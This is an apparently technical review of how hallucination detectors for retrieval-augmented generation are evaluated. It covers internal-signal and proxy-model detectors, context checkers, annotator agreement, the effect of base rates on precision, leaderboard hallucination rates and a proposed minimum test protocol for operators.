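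Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also found the similarity when they interfered with other parts of the model. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, at 14% of answers, compared with 1% for the most obscure subjects. A detector tested mainly on obscure facts could therefore perform better in testing than in use.

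The finding has a more favorable side for RAG, because details recalled from memory are one of the main things a detector of unfaithful answers should catch. A signal of recall might flag the 2016 date even though it is true. But it can't distinguish a correct reading of the passage from an incorrect one when memory plays little part in either.

Reasoning before answering may weaken the signals further. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared detectors with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps. Reasoning made answers more accurate but made the model more confident in its remaining errors. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, while the AUROC for detecting its errors from token probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774.

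In the main experiment, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of detector, model, dataset, prompt and labelling method. Methods that compare several samples were less affected than methods based on internal states or on asking the model about its own confidence. Several of the more complex detectors lost their advantage over plain perplexity.

Most of these tests used questions without documents, but one involved summarizing news articles. In that test, an attention-based detector performed worse when the generator reasoned first. This happened in all 12 comparisons when Cheng and colleagues judged the summaries by word matching, and in 7 of 12 when they judged them by meaning. Operators can't assume that a detector tested on direct answers will work equally well on a generator that reasons first.

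### Swapping the context

A direct way to address the doubts raised by the audit is to keep the answer fixed and edit the context so that the correct label changes. Suppose someone edits the ultrasound passage to give weeks 20 to 32 as the best time for pictures. The same answer is now faithful. A detector that reads only the answer will return the same hallucination score as before, while one that measures whether the context supports the answer has to return a lower score.

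CORTEX and LUMINA each contain part of this control, since they run the same answer with different contexts. In CORTEX, the subtraction should remove much of the information about the answer's style from the hidden states, but perhaps not all of it, because $\Delta h_i$ still depends on the answer's words and a trained classifier could pick up patterns in them. Removing the documents is also a much bigger change than editing one range of weeks. It shows whether the passage affects how the model processes a token, whereas the edit tests whether the detector responds correctly to what the passage states.

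ConflictQA includes documents that contradict what models have memorized, so a detector that relies on memory should do badly on those cases. RAGognizer, a detector trained together with its generator, had an AUROC of 93.8% on them, and MiniCheck, the context checker, scored 95.4%.

### Training the detector into the generator

The detectors so far read hidden states that a model learned for some other purpose. In RAGognizer, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, change the hidden states themselves. They attach a small classifier to a middle layer of the generator and train both to reduce a combined loss:

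$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hallucination}}.$$

The second term penalizes the classifier for mislabelling tokens as hallucinated or sound. With $\lambda = 1$, both terms have equal weight. Because the training signal passes back through the generator's lower layers, the model learns hidden states that make hallucinated and sound tokens easier to separate.

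Their training data also avoid two of the problems above. The facts date from after May 23, 2024, so the four generators couldn't have memorized them, and the hallucinations occurred naturally instead of being planted. Half of the prompts include the passage with the answer, and the other half contain only similar passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the hallucinated words, and its labels had an F1 of 95.4% against one person's labels on 100 responses.

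For Llama-2-7B, the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Training on correct answers alone reduced it only to 43.8%, so the hallucination labels helped substantially. The rate fell most on unanswerable prompts, from 70.9% to 11.1%, as the model learned to decline. On answerable prompts, it fell from 43.0% to 15.5%. The rate for Qwen3-4B, a newer generator, was already low and fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

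As a detector, RAGognizer identified hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth's answers to questions with an AUROC of 90.3%, without training on RAGTruth. This is the best evidence against Dubanowska and colleagues' results, since it shows that internal signals can transfer to a new dataset within a single task. Lookback Lens had the advantage of training on RAGTruth and scored 85.4%, far better than its result on ContraTales.

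The comparison with context checkers is less clear. Ridder and colleagues report an AUROC of 63.1% for MiniCheck on whole RAGTruth answers, compared with 87.4% for RAGognizer. *MuninAI* reports 95.0% for a version of MiniCheck on the same task, though on a small sample. This gap suggests that a checker's score can depend heavily on how researchers run it, so RAGognizer's lead may partly reflect a weak baseline. On ConflictQA as a whole, MiniCheck scored higher than RAGognizer, 91.7% to 89.3%.

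RAGognizer's approach works only for operators who can retrain their generator. It also ties the detector to that model, so switching to a new generator requires training again.

### Closed generators and proxy models

Most companies can't read their generator's hidden states. Singh and colleagues list three common obstacles. The generator may be a commercial service that returns only text, the system may send requests to several models, or the generator may be so large that running it again for detection doubles the computation.

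One approach uses a small open model as a proxy to read the source, question and finished answer. It computes 18 groups of features from the proxy's hidden states, attention and logit-lens predictions, then trains a set of classifiers on them. Across seven proxies with between 0.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, the best AUROC on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 for the weakest proxy to 0.837 for the strongest, and all seven beat ReDeEP.

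The scores combine RAGTruth's three tasks, so the naive rule about business overviews is a better baseline than 0.5. One of the features is the verdict of HHEM, a context checker, although the attention features contributed the most. In training, Singh and colleagues cut each source to 1,200 characters, often too little to include the evidence needed to judge an answer. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims kept out of training, the proxies' balanced accuracy was 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points below MiniCheck's 75.0%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortened sources and expect retraining to close most of it.

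Yeh and colleagues also ran LUMINA with models other than the one that generated the answers. It detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's responses at least as well with Llama-2-7B as with Llama-3-8B itself. Newer models such as Qwen3-4B also worked well for detecting hallucinations across generators.

These results solve the access problem, but they also weaken the original reason for looking inside the generator. A proxy has no record of how another model produced its answer. If it detects unfaithful answers equally well, the useful signal must come largely from reading the retrieved text and the answer, or from shortcuts in the data. The proxy is then a context checker whose result is read from its hidden states instead of its written output. The generator's own internals are still necessary for the question Wallat and colleagues asked, since only those internals could show whether the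 model took "Berlin" from the document or already knew it.

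## How labels, thresholds and hallucination rates change what a score means

Two papers reported widely different AUROCs for MiniCheck on RAGTruth's answers to questions, so a score may reflect the test as much as the detector. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know which model wrote the answers, how people labelled them, how many were hallucinated, where the errors came from and what the metric counts.

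### How far annotators agree

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, so some of a span detector's measured error on subtle cases may come from annotators' disagreement over what counts as a hallucination.

Raw agreement also looks better than it is when one label is rare. If two people each flag 5% of answers at random, they will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of them. The statistic kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement $A$ and chance agreement $A_c$,

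$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}.$$

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses. If each annotator flagged about 43% of responses, chance agreement was 51% and kappa was about 0.83, which is high. Niu and colleagues don't report agreement for each generator, but 91.8% would be barely better than chance on GPT-4's answers to questions, of which about 5% contained a hallucination.

Agreement was much lower on TRIVIA+, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in 2026. They took questions and reference texts from five existing datasets and collected answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model they couldn't name for legal reasons. The median context in TRIVIA+ is 2,800 characters long, about the same as the longest context among RAGTruth's questions. The longest context in TRIVIA+ is 94,000 characters.

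Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence, after two rounds of training. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes on each sentence, up to six where people disagreed, and dropped the least accurate annotators partway through. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.46 on cases with three independent votes. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence in it was unsupported or contradicted, and 1,123 of the 3,224 answers (35%) were.

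Even a perfect detector can score badly against imperfect labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and the annotators miss 10 of those and wrongly mark 19 of the 950 sound ones. A perfect detector flags exactly the 50 hallucinated answers, but only 40 of them were labeled as hallucinated, so its measured precision is 80%. With the 19 wrong labels, 59 answers are labeled as hallucinated, so its measured recall is 40 out of 59, or 68%.

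The labelling rules affect a detector's score as much as the annotators' care does. Additions to the source text that may be true make up 29% of the spans marked as hallucinations in RAGTruth's answers to questions, but only 8% in its summaries. A detector that accepts true additions would therefore lose much more recall on the answers than on the summaries.

Using a language model to write the labels can greatly inflate a similar model's score. Chen and colleagues labelled their test answers a second time with a prompted language model, whose labels were right 74.9% of the time. A judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.929 against those labels, but 0.692 against the human labels. The labelling model and the judge evidently made many of the same mistakes.

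### The same detector at different hallucination rates

Precision depends on how often the generator hallucinates. If a share $p$ of answers is hallucinated, and a detector has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of sound answers, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 89% ($0.40/0.45$) when half the answers are hallucinated. If only 5% are hallucinated, its precision falls to 30% ($0.04/0.135$), so about seven out of ten warnings are false.

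The hallucination rates of RAGTruth's own generators cover about that range. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) uses 5,767 of RAGTruth's answers to questions and reports rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The table applies the same detector to 1,000 answers at each rate.

| Share hallucinated | Hallucinated answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Precision |
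|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% (Llama-2-7B) | 410 | 49 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 4.4% (GPT-4) | 35 | 96 | 27% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Balanced accuracy is 85% in every row. To reach 80% precision at a hallucination rate of 5%, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of sound answers to about 1% without losing recall.

F1 includes precision, so it also changes with the hallucination rate. On RAGTruth's business overviews, GPT-4-turbo had an F1 of 78.3, with 100% recall and 64.3% precision. Hallucinations are so common in these overviews that flagging every overview would have given about the same F1.

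### Rates for current models

Published hallucination rates for newer generators come largely from leaderboards that rely on another detector. Vectara asks each model to summarize a set of articles and counts the inconsistent summaries with its own checker, HHEM. Tamber and colleagues report that the original articles were short, with a median of about 217 words. An August 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists five models with rates below 1%.

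Vectara has since replaced the articles with a larger, harder set of more than 7,700. A May 2026 snapshot reproduced in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) shows several models at about 10% to 12%. An unofficial summary from March, quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, gives 8% to 12% for GPT-5.2. Both sets of figures are second-hand and predate the newest models of late 2026. Because the articles changed, the rise from under 1% to around 10% doesn't show that models got worse.

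Detector errors also affect these rates. If the true rate is $p$, the leaderboard will show

$$q = rp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

A leaderboard whose detector has a 10% false-alarm rate would show a 10% hallucination rate for a model that never hallucinated. HHEM tends to make the opposite error and miss hallucinations. If it performed on the leaderboard's articles as it did on RAGTruth++, with 26.9% recall and no false alarms, a published rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 37%. That figure is probably too high because RAGTruth++ has unusually strict labels. Readers can't convert a published rate into a true one without knowing the detector's error rates on the same kind of text.

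An operator who wants to predict how many warnings will be false should label a sample of their own generator's answers. A summarization leaderboard is a poor substitute, especially for a system that answers questions.

### Natural errors and errors written to order

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on TRIVIA+, RAGTruth's questions and HaluEval. GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned separately for each dataset, had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations written on request are easier to detect.

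F1 exaggerates the contrast between the HaluEval and RAGTruth results because half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, while the precision, recall and accuracy figures for RAGTruth imply a hallucination rate of only about 18% in that test. AUROC doesn't depend on this rate, so it gives a fairer comparison.

| Detector | HaluEval (written to order) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
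|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT did much better on HaluEval, whose errors were written deliberately, than on RAGTruth. The judge, by contrast, caught almost the same share of hallucinations on both (87% and 86%) and flagged slightly fewer sound answers on RAGTruth (about 20%, against 24% on HaluEval). Its F1 still fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, entirely because RAGTruth has a lower hallucination rate.

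Errors generated on request seem to inflate the scores of some kinds of detector more than others. A fine-tuned detector can learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the false answers, as the probes in the answer-only audit may have done. A judge with a fixed prompt is not trained on such answers, so it cannot learn these patterns that way.

For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions for which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, in order to find more hallucinations per hour of labelling. This may have excluded subtle errors, such as a correct sentence with one wrong number. They found that word overlap made little difference to detection, but they compared only answers below the cutoff, so the result doesn't show how detectors handle the excluded answers.

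### Long contexts and thresholds

On TRIVIA+ as a whole, the judge had the best F1. Scores were lower for every detector when the context was long.

| Detector | F1, all answers | F1, contexts under 1,000 characters | F1, contexts over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| The same judge, with three examples | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |
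| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |

Hallucinations were also rarer with long contexts, at 27.8% of answers compared with 40.0% for short ones. If the judge kept its overall recall and false-alarm rate, that difference alone would lower its F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64, a drop almost exactly as large as the one in the table. By the same calculation, the difference accounts for less than half of the drop for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, so long contexts probably made those two less accurate.

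With Llama-2-7B, the internal-signal method ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.593 and an F1 of 0.535, compared with an F1 of 0.52 for flagging every answer. ReDeEP needs the full table of attention weights, which grows with the square of the text's length. For 14% of the answers, this required more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics card has, so those answers received a neutral score of 0.5. Llama-2-7B also hadn't written any of the answers, but that probably explains little of the low scores, since ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth fell only from 0.747 on Llama-2-7B's own answers to 0.737 on those of all six models.

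Chen and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model an advantage by choosing their cutoffs to maximize F1 on the test answers. They acknowledge that this may inflate the scores, and explain that the hallucination rate differed between their validation and test sets. An operator can't choose a cutoff this way because future answers have no labels. The judge returned only a yes or no, so it had no cutoff to tune, but it still had the highest F1. AUROC favors detectors that give graded scores, and on that measure SelfCheckGPT scored higher than the judge, 0.795 to 0.766.

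### When the generator changes

The base-rate table assumes that a detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same when the generator changes. Shen tested this assumption with a graph built from embeddings. Its points are the question, each passage and each sentence of the answer, and a passage and a sentence are linked if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4. Answers whose sentences link to many passages score high.

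Shen argues that weaker models generally drift away from the passages, while stronger ones stay close to the passages' wording even when wrong. Llama-2-13B, asked about a setting in the Tizen operating system, wrote about a SIM card that no passage mentioned. Neither of its sentences linked to a passage, and the answer got the lowest possible score. GPT-4, asked how to clean under a laptop's keys, added an unsupported step in wording close to the passages, and its answer got the highest possible score. On average, answers without hallucinations scored higher than hallucinated ones for all three Llama models but lower for Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

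The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. At the overall hallucination rates, the test set would contain only about 11 hallucinated answers from GPT-3.5 and six from GPT-4. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.54 for every generator except GPT-3.5, where it was 0.244. The result also depends on the similarity cutoff. Shen calls 0.4 the most informative setting because the two groups of models separate cleanly there. At 0.6 and 0.7, however, sound answers scored higher than hallucinated ones for all six generators.

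Shen also reversed the scores for GPT and Mistral answers before combining all the results, which raised the AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. Much of that gain could come from separating these answers from the Llama answers, since the Llama models hallucinated more often. Given the hallucination rates in the study, a rule based only on which group of models wrote an answer would have an AUROC of about 0.64.

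Tamber and colleagues provide firmer evidence that detectors can fail on new generators. They tested detectors on whole summaries from three collections. The summaries in one collection, AggreFact, come from older, specialized models such as BART and PEGASUS, while those in the other two come from chat models. The table shows balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the hallucination rate.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meeting summaries |
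|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% |

The four checkers score within three points of each other on the older summaries. On the newer ones, the first two do little better than chance, while the other two still perform well. The two sets of summaries differ in both their source documents and their generators, so the table doesn't isolate the cause. But an operator who chose a checker from the first column alone could easily have picked one that barely worked on the newer summaries.

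### A metric that rewards missing evidence

Two metrics called "faithfulness" can count different things. Suppose an answer has $s$ claims that the context supports, $c$ that it contradicts and $a$ that it doesn't mention. One metric measures support, and the other measures the absence of contradiction:

$$F_{\text{support}} = \frac{s}{s+c+a}, \qquad F_{\text{no contradiction}} = \frac{s+a}{s+c+a}.$$

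An answer with six supported claims, one contradicted and three unmentioned scores 0.6 if the metric is the share of claims supported by the context, and 0.9 if it is the share not contradicted. If there is no context, every claim is unmentioned, so the scores are 0 and 1.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using five ways of retrieving passages, and then with no passages at all. The same model scored the answers with DeepEval, an open-source evaluation tool. Average faithfulness was higher without passages (0.978) than with them (0.893 to 0.902).

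Bal and Puhan explain that the tool looks for claims that contradict the context, so without context there was nothing to contradict. The problem showed up in a second metric, which measures how directly the answer addresses the question. It fell to 0.287, from a range of 0.658 to 0.701. They recommend never interpreting faithfulness scores on their own.

They still take the scores of about 0.9 as a sign that their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, suppressed hallucination. The scores can't establish this, because the metric accepts claims that the passages don't mention. It would accept the 2016 date of the London election and most of what RAGTruth calls baseless information.

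### A minimum test for a detector

A test that an operator could rely on needs at least the following.

1. **Natural errors.** The answers should come from the deployed generator under its ordinary prompt, with labels from people who follow written rules. At a hallucination rate of 5%, finding 100 hallucinated answers takes about 2,000 labelled ones. Even then, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

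2. **Results by type of error.** In TRIVIA+, one version of SelfCheckGPT caught 86.8% of answers that contradicted the context but 59.3% of those that only added to it. The published percentages imply that just 27 of the roughly 224 hallucinated test answers were of the second kind, so the overall score hid the weakness. The test should also report separately on errors that reuse the context's words and numbers, as the ultrasound answer does.

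3. **An answer-only control.** The detector runs again without the context, to show how much of its score comes from the answer alone.

4. **A swapped-context control.** Each answer appears once with a passage that supports it and once with an edited passage that doesn't. The result is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the unsupported version the higher hallucination score.

5. **A threshold set on the deployed generator.** The operator chooses the cutoff on one labelled sample and measures recall and false alarms on another. Publishing both figures along with the hallucination rate lets other operators work out the precision they could expect at their own rate. A new generator needs a new sample, because both the rate and the kinds of error may change.
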